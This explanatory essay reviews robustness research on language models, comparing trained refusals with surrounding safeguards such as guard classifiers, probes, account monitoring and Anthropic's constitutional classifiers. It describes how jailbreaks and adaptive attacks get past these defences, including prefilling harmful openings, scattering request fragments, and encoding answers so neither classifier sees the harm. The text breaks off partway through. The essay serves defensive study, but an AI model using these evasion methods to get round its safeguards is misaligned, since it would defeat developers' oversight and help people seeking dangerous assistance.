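# Hardening AI models or studying whole safeguarded systems: what robustness research should examine

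## What separates a robust model from a safeguarded system?

Companies that sell access to large language models try to stop them from helping people do serious harm, and some users try to get that help anyway. Robustness research studies how well the protections hold up against such users. A company can train the model itself to refuse them reliably. It can also add safeguards around the model: separate programs that check its inputs and outputs, limits on use, account bans, and staff who review suspicious cases. Researchers disagree about which of these deserves most of their attention.

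In that disagreement, "the model" means the trained network alone. The deployed system is the model plus everything between it and the user, and each protective component is a safeguard. Model-level robustness is how well the model on its own keeps to its intended behaviour when someone designs inputs to make it fail.

### Attacks and how researchers score them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model or a system to give help it should refuse. The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it obtains a harmful answer. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a shared test from an industry consortium, uses a plain division:

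$$ASR = \frac{N_{\text{violating}}}{N_{\text{evaluated}}}$$

The attack success rate is the fraction of judged answers under attack that the judge marks as violating. MLCommons pairs this with a baseline unsafe-response rate, the same fraction for requests with no attack applied. If a model already answers 20 of 100 dangerous requests without an attack, an attack with a 25% success rate adds only five percentage points.

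The measured success rate also depends on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers gave a model the same harmful requests several times, word for word. The "success rate" was 100% when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase, and 50% when a language model graded the content of the answers. The number of tries also affects the rate. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) gave one attack 40 tries at each request and counted a success if any of them worked. And some of the "harmful" requests in these test sets aren't harmful. An earlier study reported success above 80% on "political activities", a conclusion that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calls misleading.

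An adaptive attack is designed or tuned to beat a particular defence. Defences often do well against older attacks but fail against adaptive ones. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tailored attacks to nine image-classifier defences newly accepted at a leading machine learning conference, and circumvented seven.

The opposite error is a false refusal, in which the system blocks a harmless request or the model declines it. A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so an attack success rate is hard to interpret without a false refusal rate.

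### Two requests on their way through a system

Suppose two people write to the same chatbot. One wants instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen and has reworded the request to disguise it. The other, a nursing student, asks how the same pathogen spreads on a hospital ward. The scores in this example are invented, but the order of the steps is typical.

The input check comes first. A guard classifier, a separate and usually smaller model, gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1 for how harmful it looks. The score is based only on the text of the prompt, sometimes with the earlier conversation, and determines only whether the prompt goes on to the main model. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. The disguised request scores 0.4 and the student's question, which names a pathogen outright, scores 0.45, so both pass. If the company lowered the threshold to 0.42, the system would block the student's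 question but still pass the attacker's request.

Next the model decides whether to answer and what to write. It has the conversation, any instructions the company placed before it, and what it learned in training. Its input usually doesn't show who is typing or what that person asked last week. The disguise works, and the model writes the requested instructions. It answers the student with a paragraph about droplets and hand-washing.

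Before either user sees anything, an output check scores the response. Some output checks read only the response, while an exchange classifier judges it together with the prompt. The system now has better information than it had from the prompt alone, because an attacker can disguise a question more easily than a useful answer. It withholds the instructions, which score 0.8, and releases the student's paragraph, which scores 0.1.

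The system also keeps a log of each account's activity. Because the log covers many requests, it can reveal a pattern over days or weeks that looks like attempted misuse, which a check on one message can't do. Fifteen slightly reworded versions of the same request are much stronger evidence than one blocked answer, which might mean nothing. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers who build on its models, OpenAI can block the identifier of an individual end user, and the developer's whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

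Human reviewers act last and have the most information. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, automated tools flag an account or a conversation, and trained staff then assess the exchange, the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time. They can't take back an answer that the attacker has already received, but they can judge intent. A reviewer who opened the nursing student's file would probably clear it in a minute, but if the input check had blocked her question, a reviewer may well never open the file.

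OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026 about its flagship model, groups the protections similarly into refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats.

### The system as a wrapper

McKenzie and colleagues offer a compact notation for the automatic part of this. Let *m* be the model, a function that turns a prompt *q* into a response *m(q)*. Let *f_q* and *f_r* be the classifiers that score the prompt and the response, and let *t_q* and *t_r* be their thresholds. The wrapped system *p(m)* is then

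$$p(m)(q) = \begin{cases} m(q) & \text{if } f_q(q) < t_q \text{ and } f_r(m(q)) < t_r \\ \text{an empty response} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The user gets the model's answer only if both scores are below their thresholds. McKenzie and colleagues judge the harm of that answer against the attacker's original, undisguised request, so an attacker who rewords a question until it is harmless and gets a harmless answer has not succeeded. The formula leaves out the account log and the reviewers because it considers each prompt separately.

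For a fixed list of prompts, the wrapper either passes the model's answer along unchanged or returns nothing, so it can't raise the attack success rate or lower the false refusal rate. The thresholds set the trade-off between the two rates. To compare classifiers fairly, McKenzie and colleagues tuned every system to refuse 15% of a set of benign queries, a rate they call impractically high for most applications.

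A strong system can contain a weak model. McKenzie and colleagues took Qwen3-14B, a model whose parameters anyone can download, and wrapped it in classifiers they made by prompting another model. An attack that worked well on the bare model never succeeded against the safeguarded system on a set of unambiguously harmful requests, but an attack they built for the whole pipeline did much better.

In this picture, a wrapper never makes a given model less safe, but it can change which of two models is safer to deploy. Suppose 100 jailbreaks get 40 harmful answers from model A and only 10 from model B, and both models are then given the same classifiers. The classifiers catch 38 of A's 40 harmful answers, because those come from crude attacks. They catch only 2 of B's 10, because most attacks subtle enough to get past B's training also get past the classifiers. The system around A now fails on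 2% of attempts and the system around B on 8%, so someone who had tested only the bare models would have picked the wrong one.

Real systems can also do worse than the formula allows, because they do more than filter. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed machine learning systems with millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, they report that vulnerabilities often came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. One model would fail to stop an invalid input, and later models would then process data they weren't built to handle. Making each model more accurate did not fix these errors.

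### Three cases on the boundary

One way to sort safeguards is to ask which ones remain when someone downloads the model's parameters and runs them at home. Trained refusal comes with the download, so it belongs to the model. System prompts and linear probes don't, so they belong to the system. A system prompt is the set of instructions a company places before the user's message, and a linear probe is a simple classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes text.

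None of the three fits the test's classification perfectly. A system prompt doesn't block anything. In the notation above, it changes *m(q)* to *m(s + q)*, where *s* is the company's text, and its effect depends entirely on how reliably training has taught the model to follow such text. Strictly speaking, a benchmark that adds a system prompt no longer tests the bare model, but it still mostly measures what the model's training achieved.

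Activation probes are harder to classify. A probe doesn't change what the model writes, so McKenzie and colleagues group probes with text classifiers, apart from "in-model defenses" that alter the model's own behaviour. OpenAI also counts the activation classifiers it added for GPT-5.6 as part of its "system level stack". But the formula for a wrapped system treats the model as a closed box with text going in and text coming out, while a probe reads the model's internal activations. Research on probes is therefore system research that uses the tools of model research. If the developer retrains the model, those activations shift, and somebody has to check the probe again and perhaps refit it.

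Even trained refusal, which is part of the model, can partly depend on the rest of the system. A developer who knows that good classifiers will surround the model may train it to refuse less, so that it turns away fewer people with legitimate questions, such as nursing students. The model's behaviour, even on its own, then reflects a decision about the system. Guard classifiers are also models, and attackers can target them in the same ways.

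### How the dispute began

The argument about models and systems is older than chatbots. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that a tiny change to the pixels of a photograph, too small for a person to notice, could make an image classifier give a different label. A large literature on defences followed, and most of it played by one set of rules. The attacker receives a random image *x* with the correct label *y* and may add a change δ, as long as δ is smaller than some limit ε. The attacker looks for the change that makes the classifier's error *L* as large as possible:

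$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p < \varepsilon} L(x + \delta, y)$$

The defender's score is the classifier's accuracy on the altered images.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted well over fifty papers that used these rules and asked who would attack that way. They found no compelling example of a real product where an attacker would need to make a change nobody could see. The standard example was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car, but they pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead. They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Many of the defences made errors on such inputs more common, which left the classifier more vulnerable to this attack. MLCommons's baseline unsafe-response rate, which is measured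 on unaltered requests, guards against much the same oversight in language models. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, partly disagreed with the others, arguing that research on small changes may eventually improve security if it reveals something basic about neural networks.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) takes its title from the calculation that most academic attacks rely on. It describes how Facebook fights spam with four layers, which check for automated activity, illegitimate access, abnormal behaviour and forbidden content, in that order. An academic paper would attack the content classifier, which is the last layer, and a blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer blocked them. Yet of 88 papers on attacks and defences from the four top security conferences of 2019 to 2021, only 20% experimented on real machine learning systems.

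Apruzzese and colleagues went through phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector in July 2022. They picked out 100 that looked like deliberate evasion and found simple tricks such as blurred or cropped logos, though they admit they can't be certain no gradients were involved. The sample also contained only pages the detector had marked as uncertain, so it would have missed a gradient-based attack good enough to make the detector confidently wrong. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that detects network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of any concrete evidence that a real intruder has used gradients, but it adds no new evidence.

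Part of this criticism doesn't apply to language models, because jailbreaks don't have to be invisible and people do type them. The part about systems still applies in full.

### The argument from context

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the dispute its best-known form for language models, in an essay called *AI safety is not a model property*. It is mainly about misuse, and the core of it goes like this:

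1. Whether help with a task counts as misuse depends on context, above all on what the user will do with the result.
2. The model lacks that context, and an adversary can keep it from the model.
3. So a model that has to decide alone will either refuse a great deal of ordinary work or help some people who mean harm.
4. Therefore defences against misuse must sit primarily outside the model.

Their clearest example is phishing. The malice in a phishing email is in the linked web page, which the model has no access to, so the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails. Email scanners and lists of bad web addresses can check the link, and they work no matter who or what wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also think an account is far easier to judge after the fact than a single request is on the spot, since an account may have hundreds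 of queries.

Cullen (2024) replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor two months later in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some interventions make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either one don't help. That general claim is hard to disagree with, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that aligning models isn't useless. The reply is stronger when applied to the premises of their argument.

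Premise 1 is very plausible for emails but much less plausible for some other content. Narayanan and Kapoor grant exceptions for content that is wrong however it is used, such as sexual images of children. McKenzie and colleagues used requests that were meant to be another kind of exception, because any compliant answer would have to contain information that could cause severe harm. The disagreement probably depends mainly on how many dangerous requests are like these and how many are like the phishing email.

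Premise 2 has weakened since 2024. The model in the phishing example writes one email and is given nothing else. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as able, with the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model that carries out every step has much of the plan in its context. But it still can't verify that the user has permission, and a hired security tester and a thief may ask for exactly the same work.

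The step from 3 to 4 is the weakest because it requires certainty, which no safeguard provides, including email scanners. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a model would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering for us to be sure it couldn't assist bioterrorists. Evtimov and colleagues use the usual standard in computer security, which is to make an attack not worth carrying out. A model that refuses most of the time can help meet that standard.

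The argument from context also applies to classifiers. An input classifier receives the same prompt as the model, and an output classifier receives little more, so neither has the facts about the user that the model lacks. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, their argument supports using account histories, human reviewers and downstream defences, and it counts against relying on classifiers about as much as against relying on trained refusals.

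## How far has hardening the model itself come?

A model that refuses most of the time is useful, but how often it refuses can change a lot when someone is trying to break it. Researchers have worked longest on hardening image classifiers, where the problem is simplest, and much of what they now try on language models comes from that work.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters until its errors on the training examples are small. Adversarial training first makes each example as difficult as possible, and then adjusts the parameters to get the difficult version right. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) put the two steps into a single objective. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use this version of it:

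$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem familiar from image research, where here each pixel can change by at most 8 on a scale of 255. The outer part is the defender's problem of choosing parameters θ that keep the average error small even after the attack. In practice, the training program runs the attack on every image before training the model on it. With the usual ten-step attack, a round of training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

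In a toy example with invented numbers, a classifier adds up the features of a picture and labels it "cat" if the total is above zero. One picture of a cat has a strong feature worth 1 and ten faint features worth 0.1 each, and an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.2. Classifier A counts all eleven features and gets 2, while classifier B counts only the strong one and gets 1. A scores better under ordinary training because its total is further above zero. But the attacker can take 0.2 off each of A's eleven features, which lowers its total to −0.2 and makes it mislabel the picture. B loses only 0.2, so its total is 0.8 and its label is still correct. B therefore scores better under adversarial training, which uses the totals after the attack.

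This makes B less accurate on ordinary pictures. If someone photographs the cat from behind and the strong feature falls to −0.5, the faint features still bring A's total to 0.5, so A gets the right answer while B gets it wrong.

### A decade of image classifiers

The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that alter the photographs. A network's accuracy on the altered photographs is called its robust accuracy. In late 2020, the public leaderboard, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, listed a normally trained network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 0% robust accuracy. The network from the 2017 paper had a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and the best network listed then had 65.87%.

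Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, went through all 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench's catalogue, the newest of them from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reached 75.28%. So the record rose by about 22 points in the first few years and by less than ten in the next four, and a change that people can barely see still defeats the best network on about a quarter of the pictures. (It gets 6.4% of them wrong with no attack at all.)

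Robust models also tend to be less accurate on unaltered pictures, as classifier B was. Bunzel complains that papers on robustness almost never report what a normally trained model would have scored. Where he could match a robust model with a normal one of exactly the same architecture, the robust one was on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures, depending on the test.

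More computing power probably won't close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to the results, which flatten out near 90% accuracy. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. They also showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated that humans level off near 90% too, because about one altered picture in ten no longer looks like what its label says. The human study was small, but if its estimate is right, today's 75% should be compared with 90% rather than 100%.

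Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for why this is so hard. Starting from random noise, they generated images that a network confidently labels as a given class, such as "cat", and estimated how many independent directions those images vary in. Natural photographs of one class vary in about 10 directions by one of their measures, while the images the network labels "cat" vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible for a CIFAR-10 image. A set that large passes very close to every possible image, so a tiny change to a picture of a dog is enough to make the network label it a cat. Across 18 networks, the ones with smaller sets were more robust, as the explanation predicts. This correlation doesn't prove that shrinking the sets would fix the problem. Even the most robust networks had sets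 vastly larger than those of natural photographs, which suggests that adversarial training has dealt with only a small part of the problem.

### Why the recipe doesn't carry over to language

The objective above needs a limit on the attacker, a definition of error, and a way to find the worst case. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that all three are missing for language models.

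In attacks on image models, researchers allow only changes small enough to leave a cat recognizable as a cat. The right answer depends on the image, so replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog doesn't count as an attack. Jailbreaks have no such limit, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt was. Every possible prompt is therefore a legitimate attack, including role play, very long inputs, strings of gibberish and slow persuasion over many turns.

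The error is no easier to identify, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers usually use another language model as the judge, and Rando and colleagues point out that people who aren't experts have trouble telling whether bomb-making instructions would work. They also warn that a defence containing a filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly and still miss the same harmful answers that the judge misses.

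Finding the worst case is hard even with an agreed definition. An attacker can change a pixel slightly and calculate whether that helped, but words can't be changed by small amounts, and Rando and colleagues describe automated search over them as close to random. The best attacks on language models often come from people. People can't supply attacks in a training loop that runs millions of times, so a developer can't simply copy the method that worked, slowly, for images.

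Some researchers think language models should be easier to harden than image classifiers, because a classifier has to give the right label in every context, while a language model only has to never produce certain things, such as instructions for explosives. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers. The simpler goal also ignores false refusals, such as refusing to help a quarry engineer who needs information about explosives.

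### What developers train instead

The basic method is refusal training, in which the developer shows the model examples of good refusals and then rewards the responses graders prefer. It works very well against people who ask directly for harmful help. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two small models on 330 harmful instructions before and after such training. The rate of harmful answers fell from 85.4% to 2.1% for Gemma-7B and from 68.6% to zero for Llama-2-7B.

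Latent adversarial training, one of several other methods that try to make refusals hold up under attack, keeps the min-max idea but moves the attack inside the model, disturbing its activations and training it to behave well anyway. Because activations are continuous, a program can calculate which small disturbance is worst, and it is easy to state a limit on the disturbance's size. Researchers hope that a model which withstands any disturbance within that limit also withstands the prompts that would have caused it. But nobody has a good way to translate a limit on disturbances to activations into a limit on what an attacker can type. Rando and colleagues call this kind of training "virtual" and list it among the defences whose security nobody can formally quantify.

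Circuit breakers also work on the activations. The developer trains the model so that when its internal state starts to resemble those that accompany harmful output, the state shifts away from them and the harmful answer breaks off. This ought to help against unfamiliar attacks, because two very different prompts for the same dangerous answer should lead to similar internal states as the model produces it. Rando and colleagues are sceptical because researchers once detected adversarial images by similar means, and newer attacks got past the detectors.

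Deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, teaches a model the text of the company's safety rules and trains it to reason through them before it answers. A related method lets the model reason for longer on each request, which may help it recognize disguised harmful requests that it would miss on a quick reading. According to Rando and colleagues, people who argue that newer models are harder to attack than older ones cite, among other works, a study of longer reasoning by Zaremba and colleagues (2025). Unlike the other methods, longer reasoning requires extra computation for every request.

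It isn't clear how much of this reaches real products. McKenzie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no major developer was publicly known to have adopted adversarial training or circuit breakers. They suggested that extra false refusals and the complexity of the methods might be deterring developers. They probably meant adversarial training that searches for attacks as it runs, because developers do fine-tune their models on attacks that people have already found.

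### Refusals a few words deep

Qi and colleagues found that refusal training changes less than one might expect. They took harmful requests together with harmful answers, and at each position *k* in the answer they measured how far the trained model's predictions for the next token (a word or piece of a word) differed from those of the untrained model:

$$D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\ \|\ \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

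Here *x* is the request and *y* with the subscript is the part of the answer before position *k*. The difference is zero if the two models make identical predictions. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the untrained one did.

They also tested the reverse, taking models without safety training and starting each response with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Adding this opening reduced harmful answers almost as much as safety training had, because a text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

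The reverse is also true. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful output rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. They argue that many known jailbreaks work this way, because the attacker only has to get the model past its opening words. A few further training steps on harmful examples also undid the refusals, and the biggest changes were again in the first tokens.

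The paper's explanation of why training makes a model's safety depend on the first few words of its response is convincing. People who write example responses don't write ones that start to help with a burglary and then stop halfway. And when the developer rewards the model for its own responses, a model that has learned to open with "I cannot" almost never produces a harmful opening, so it isn't rewarded for recovering from one and doesn't learn how.

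This suggests training models on responses that begin harmfully and then turn back to a refusal. Qi and colleagues report that this often made models meaningfully more robust to some common attacks. A later paper, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), describes a staged training method and measures how strongly it pushes down each token of an unsafe response, compared with a standard preference-training method. Across three models, the total effect was about three times as large. Between positions 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, the average was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the standard method. The models also resisted attacks better when the attacker supplied the opening of the response. These results are good evidence that shallowness is a fixable defect of training, but weaker evidence of general robustness, because deeper refusals should stop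 this particular kind of attack.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives a slightly different diagnosis. Researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer. The model's activations at that marker separated harmful from harmless text very clearly, and more clearly the longer the answer had run. Activations at the ordinary words of the answer separated them much less clearly. So the network seems to contain the information that something has gone wrong, but that information doesn't guide what the model writes. Using a probe to read it adds a safeguard but doesn't harden the model itself.

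### What happened when attackers adapted

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of published defences so far. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 recent defences with methods tuned to each one, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a public competition with more than 500 participants. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks broke all 12, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

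Ten of the 12 defenses were aimed mainly at prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for its user. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were aimed at jailbreaks.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Result of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% success against each |
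| Training the model | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%; success in every case tested; 96% |
| Filters on inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% against the first three; 71% against PIGuard |
| Hidden checks the attacker isn't meant to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 76% against MELON, or 95% with knowledge of its design |

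Only three of the 12 defences trained the model, and four were filters. The filters did hardly better than the trained models, so the study doesn't show that safeguards around the model work better than training it. Nasr and colleagues add that the rates aren't comparable across defences, because they mostly kept each defence's original test.

The most telling result for model training concerns MetaSecAlign, whose developers reported a 2% attack success rate on a public set of prompt injections. Adaptive attacks on the same benchmark succeeded 96% of the time. The model had learned to resist very little beyond the attacks in the set. Nasr and colleagues connect this to the history of image classifiers, where training against a fixed collection of attacks also failed, and only training that searched for new attacks as it went produced real robustness. These language defences had mostly left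 out that search, which is the maximization step in the min-max objective.

One reason to be careful with these numbers is that the attackers had generous conditions. Against the filters, the automated attack received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a company wouldn't normally reveal. This matters less than it seems, because the human participants had only limited feedback and still did better. On a subset of cases that both attempted, the humans collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

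Second, Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken at all, and deliberately did not study how hard it was to break. They say that a defence isn't secure if it falls to a day's work on a cluster of commodity chips, which is right by the standards of cryptography. But most people who want to misuse a chatbot have neither the cluster nor the expertise, and a defence that stops them still has some value.

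Latent adversarial training, deliberative alignment and longer reasoning weren't among the 12 either, so the study doesn't show that they fail. But it is a reason to distrust any claim about them that rests on a fixed list of old attacks.

### Steady gains, or yesterday's attacks?

On an optimistic reading, models are getting harder to attack with each generation. Most of this training happens once, and every later request benefits without extra computation, whereas a guard classifier has to process each message again. Refusal training has brought very large gains against plain requests, and it seems possible to reduce the fault that Qi and colleagues found. Even the image record supports this view, since robustness rose from 0% to 75% under a strong attack that the whole field agreed on.

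Rando and colleagues take the pessimistic view that each of these gains is against earlier attacks. They accept that newer models may well be harder to attack in general, but argue that the improvement is in the average case. They claim that worst-case performance has barely changed, since most models still produce harmful output when somebody attacks them properly.

These two readings conflict less than they appear to. For phishing emails, the average case matters most, so training that stops 95 out of 100 attempts does a great deal of good. But if the harm is help with a pathogen, one success by a capable attacker could outweigh all the refusals, and the evidence that training alone can prevent that success is poor. The optimists are right that there has been real progress, but I don't think it has been on the problem that worries people most.

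A record of the expert hours, attempts and computing needed to break each new model would help settle the matter. If that effort rose steadily from one generation to the next, the optimistic reading would hold even for serious attackers, since security usually means only that an attack takes more effort than it is worth. Image researchers can track their slow progress because AutoAttack is strong and everyone uses it. Language researchers have no equivalent, so a falling attack success rate can mean either a better model or an outdated attack.

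Rando and colleagues propose getting such a measure by returning to small, precisely defined problems, and they mention jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length prefix as one possible example. These problems are open to the objection Gilmer and colleagues made to the image field's rules, that they are artificial. Rando and colleagues accept this but argue that if researchers can't solve a carefully limited version, they have little hope of solving the real one.

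## What have classifiers around a model achieved in deployment?

Rando and colleagues want researchers to narrow the problem until they can measure progress on it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, narrowed it differently, by setting aside most jailbreaks and concentrating on universal ones, only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It relied more on separate classifiers than on further training of the model.

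Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, define a universal jailbreak as one strategy that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field and produces detailed answers. They chose this target because they worry about people without scientific training, who need help with many steps, can't check whether an answer is correct, and gain little from general remarks. An attack that works on one question in ten is little use to such people, but a universal jailbreak in effect gives them a model without safeguards.

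### Classifiers trained from written rules

The method starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules defining permitted and forbidden content. In chemistry, the rules permit high-school lessons and the properties of household chemicals, and forbid help with purifying restricted substances. A language model without refusal training then writes questions and answers to fit each rule. The developers create more examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting these in the style of known jailbreaks, and they add a large pool of ordinary harmless text. They then train the classifiers, which are also language models, on all of this text. When a new danger appears, the developers can edit the rules and generate new examples without retraining the chatbot.

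The first version had an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier read only the model's answer. After every token, it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate crossed a threshold. Chat services show text as the model produces it, so checking only the finished answer would mean either acting after users had seen harmful text or making every user wait.

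### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part over two months. They all tried to get answers to the same ten dangerous questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a plausible range from 3,200 to 7,400. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The most successful participant obtained fully detailed answers to six questions across all their submissions.

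One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but it depended on a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues don't count this against the classifiers, which is fair if the question is how good the classifiers are. But an attacker wouldn't care which part had failed, and someone testing only the classifiers would not have found the error.

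Sharma and colleagues also reran a sample of the participants' prompts with parts of the system switched off. A Claude model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Safety training lowered this to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The classifiers therefore seem to account for nearly all of the reduction. But the comparison somewhat understates the effect of safety training, because the participants had been attacking a model that already had it, and many of their prompts were probably written to get past refusals. The 16% figure is low because participants often softened a question so much that a full answer did little harm.

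The same paper has a simple model of what this means for a real weapons project. It treats the project as a series of steps and gives the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each one. For ten steps, the chance of a detailed answer every time is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative, and the calculation holds only if the steps are independent. They aren't independent when the attacker has a universal jailbreak, because it gets detailed answers at every step.

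The prototype was also unusable as a product, since it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. For the next version, the developers lengthened the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. This version guarded a newer Claude against questions about chemical weapons. Automatically generated jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations tested. With a broader constitution covering all four kinds of weapon, the false refusal rate was higher, at about 1.74%.

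In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a version of Claude guarded by classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people passed at least one level and together spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four people then did, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

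Anthropic gives two reasons why the challenge was easier than a real attack. A grading program told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, but a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could watch for users who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weakness. Both points are reasonable, but the private bounty had ended without a universal jailbreak after a similar number of hours, while participants in the public challenge found one in six or seven days.

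### Harm that neither classifier could see

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further attacks on the two-classifier design, which revealed a structural weakness. In some attacks, the user scattered fragments of a harmful request through a long harmless text for the model to reassemble. In others, the model disguised its answer, sometimes so that it made sense only when read with the prompt.

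Suppose a prompt sets up a word game and the model replies with a story that follows the game's rules. The input classifier receives only the prompt, which looks like a strange but harmless game, and the output classifier receives only the story, which also looks harmless. Someone with both texts could work out that the story is a set of instructions.

Attacks like these also make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. It got 74.2% right when asked normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model did only slightly better than chance under the first attack and kept about half of its advantage over chance under the second. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may get unreliable answers, and a person with no training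 can't tell which ones are wrong.

It would be risky to rely on attacks making the model less capable. The two attacks differed widely in how much they reduced its capability, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find others that reduce it less. Neither attack used the kind of disguise that depends on the prompt, so the effect of that disguise on capability is still unknown.

### The 2026 system step by step

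The first change was to use an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt alone and then keeps scoring the whole exchange as the model writes. The developers used the existing input classifier, which did this well without special training. It was larger than the old output classifier, however, and the safeguards cost 50% more to run than before.

The second change was a cascade. A cheap classifier reads everything, and only the exchanges that it finds suspicious go to an expensive one. A flag at the first stage leads to a second look and not to a refusal, so the cheap classifier can afford to raise many false alarms. If the first stage costs *c₁* per exchange, the second costs *c₂*, and a fraction *e* of traffic goes on to the second, the average cost is

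$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

In Anthropic's cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second, and about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. With the second stage's compute, *c₂*, set to 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half of what running the second-stage classifier on everything would use. Together with newer models and better engineering, the cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute, so it was the obvious place to look for further savings.

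The third change replaced the first stage with a linear probe, which multiplies the activations from every layer of Claude by a set of learned weights and adds up the results:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

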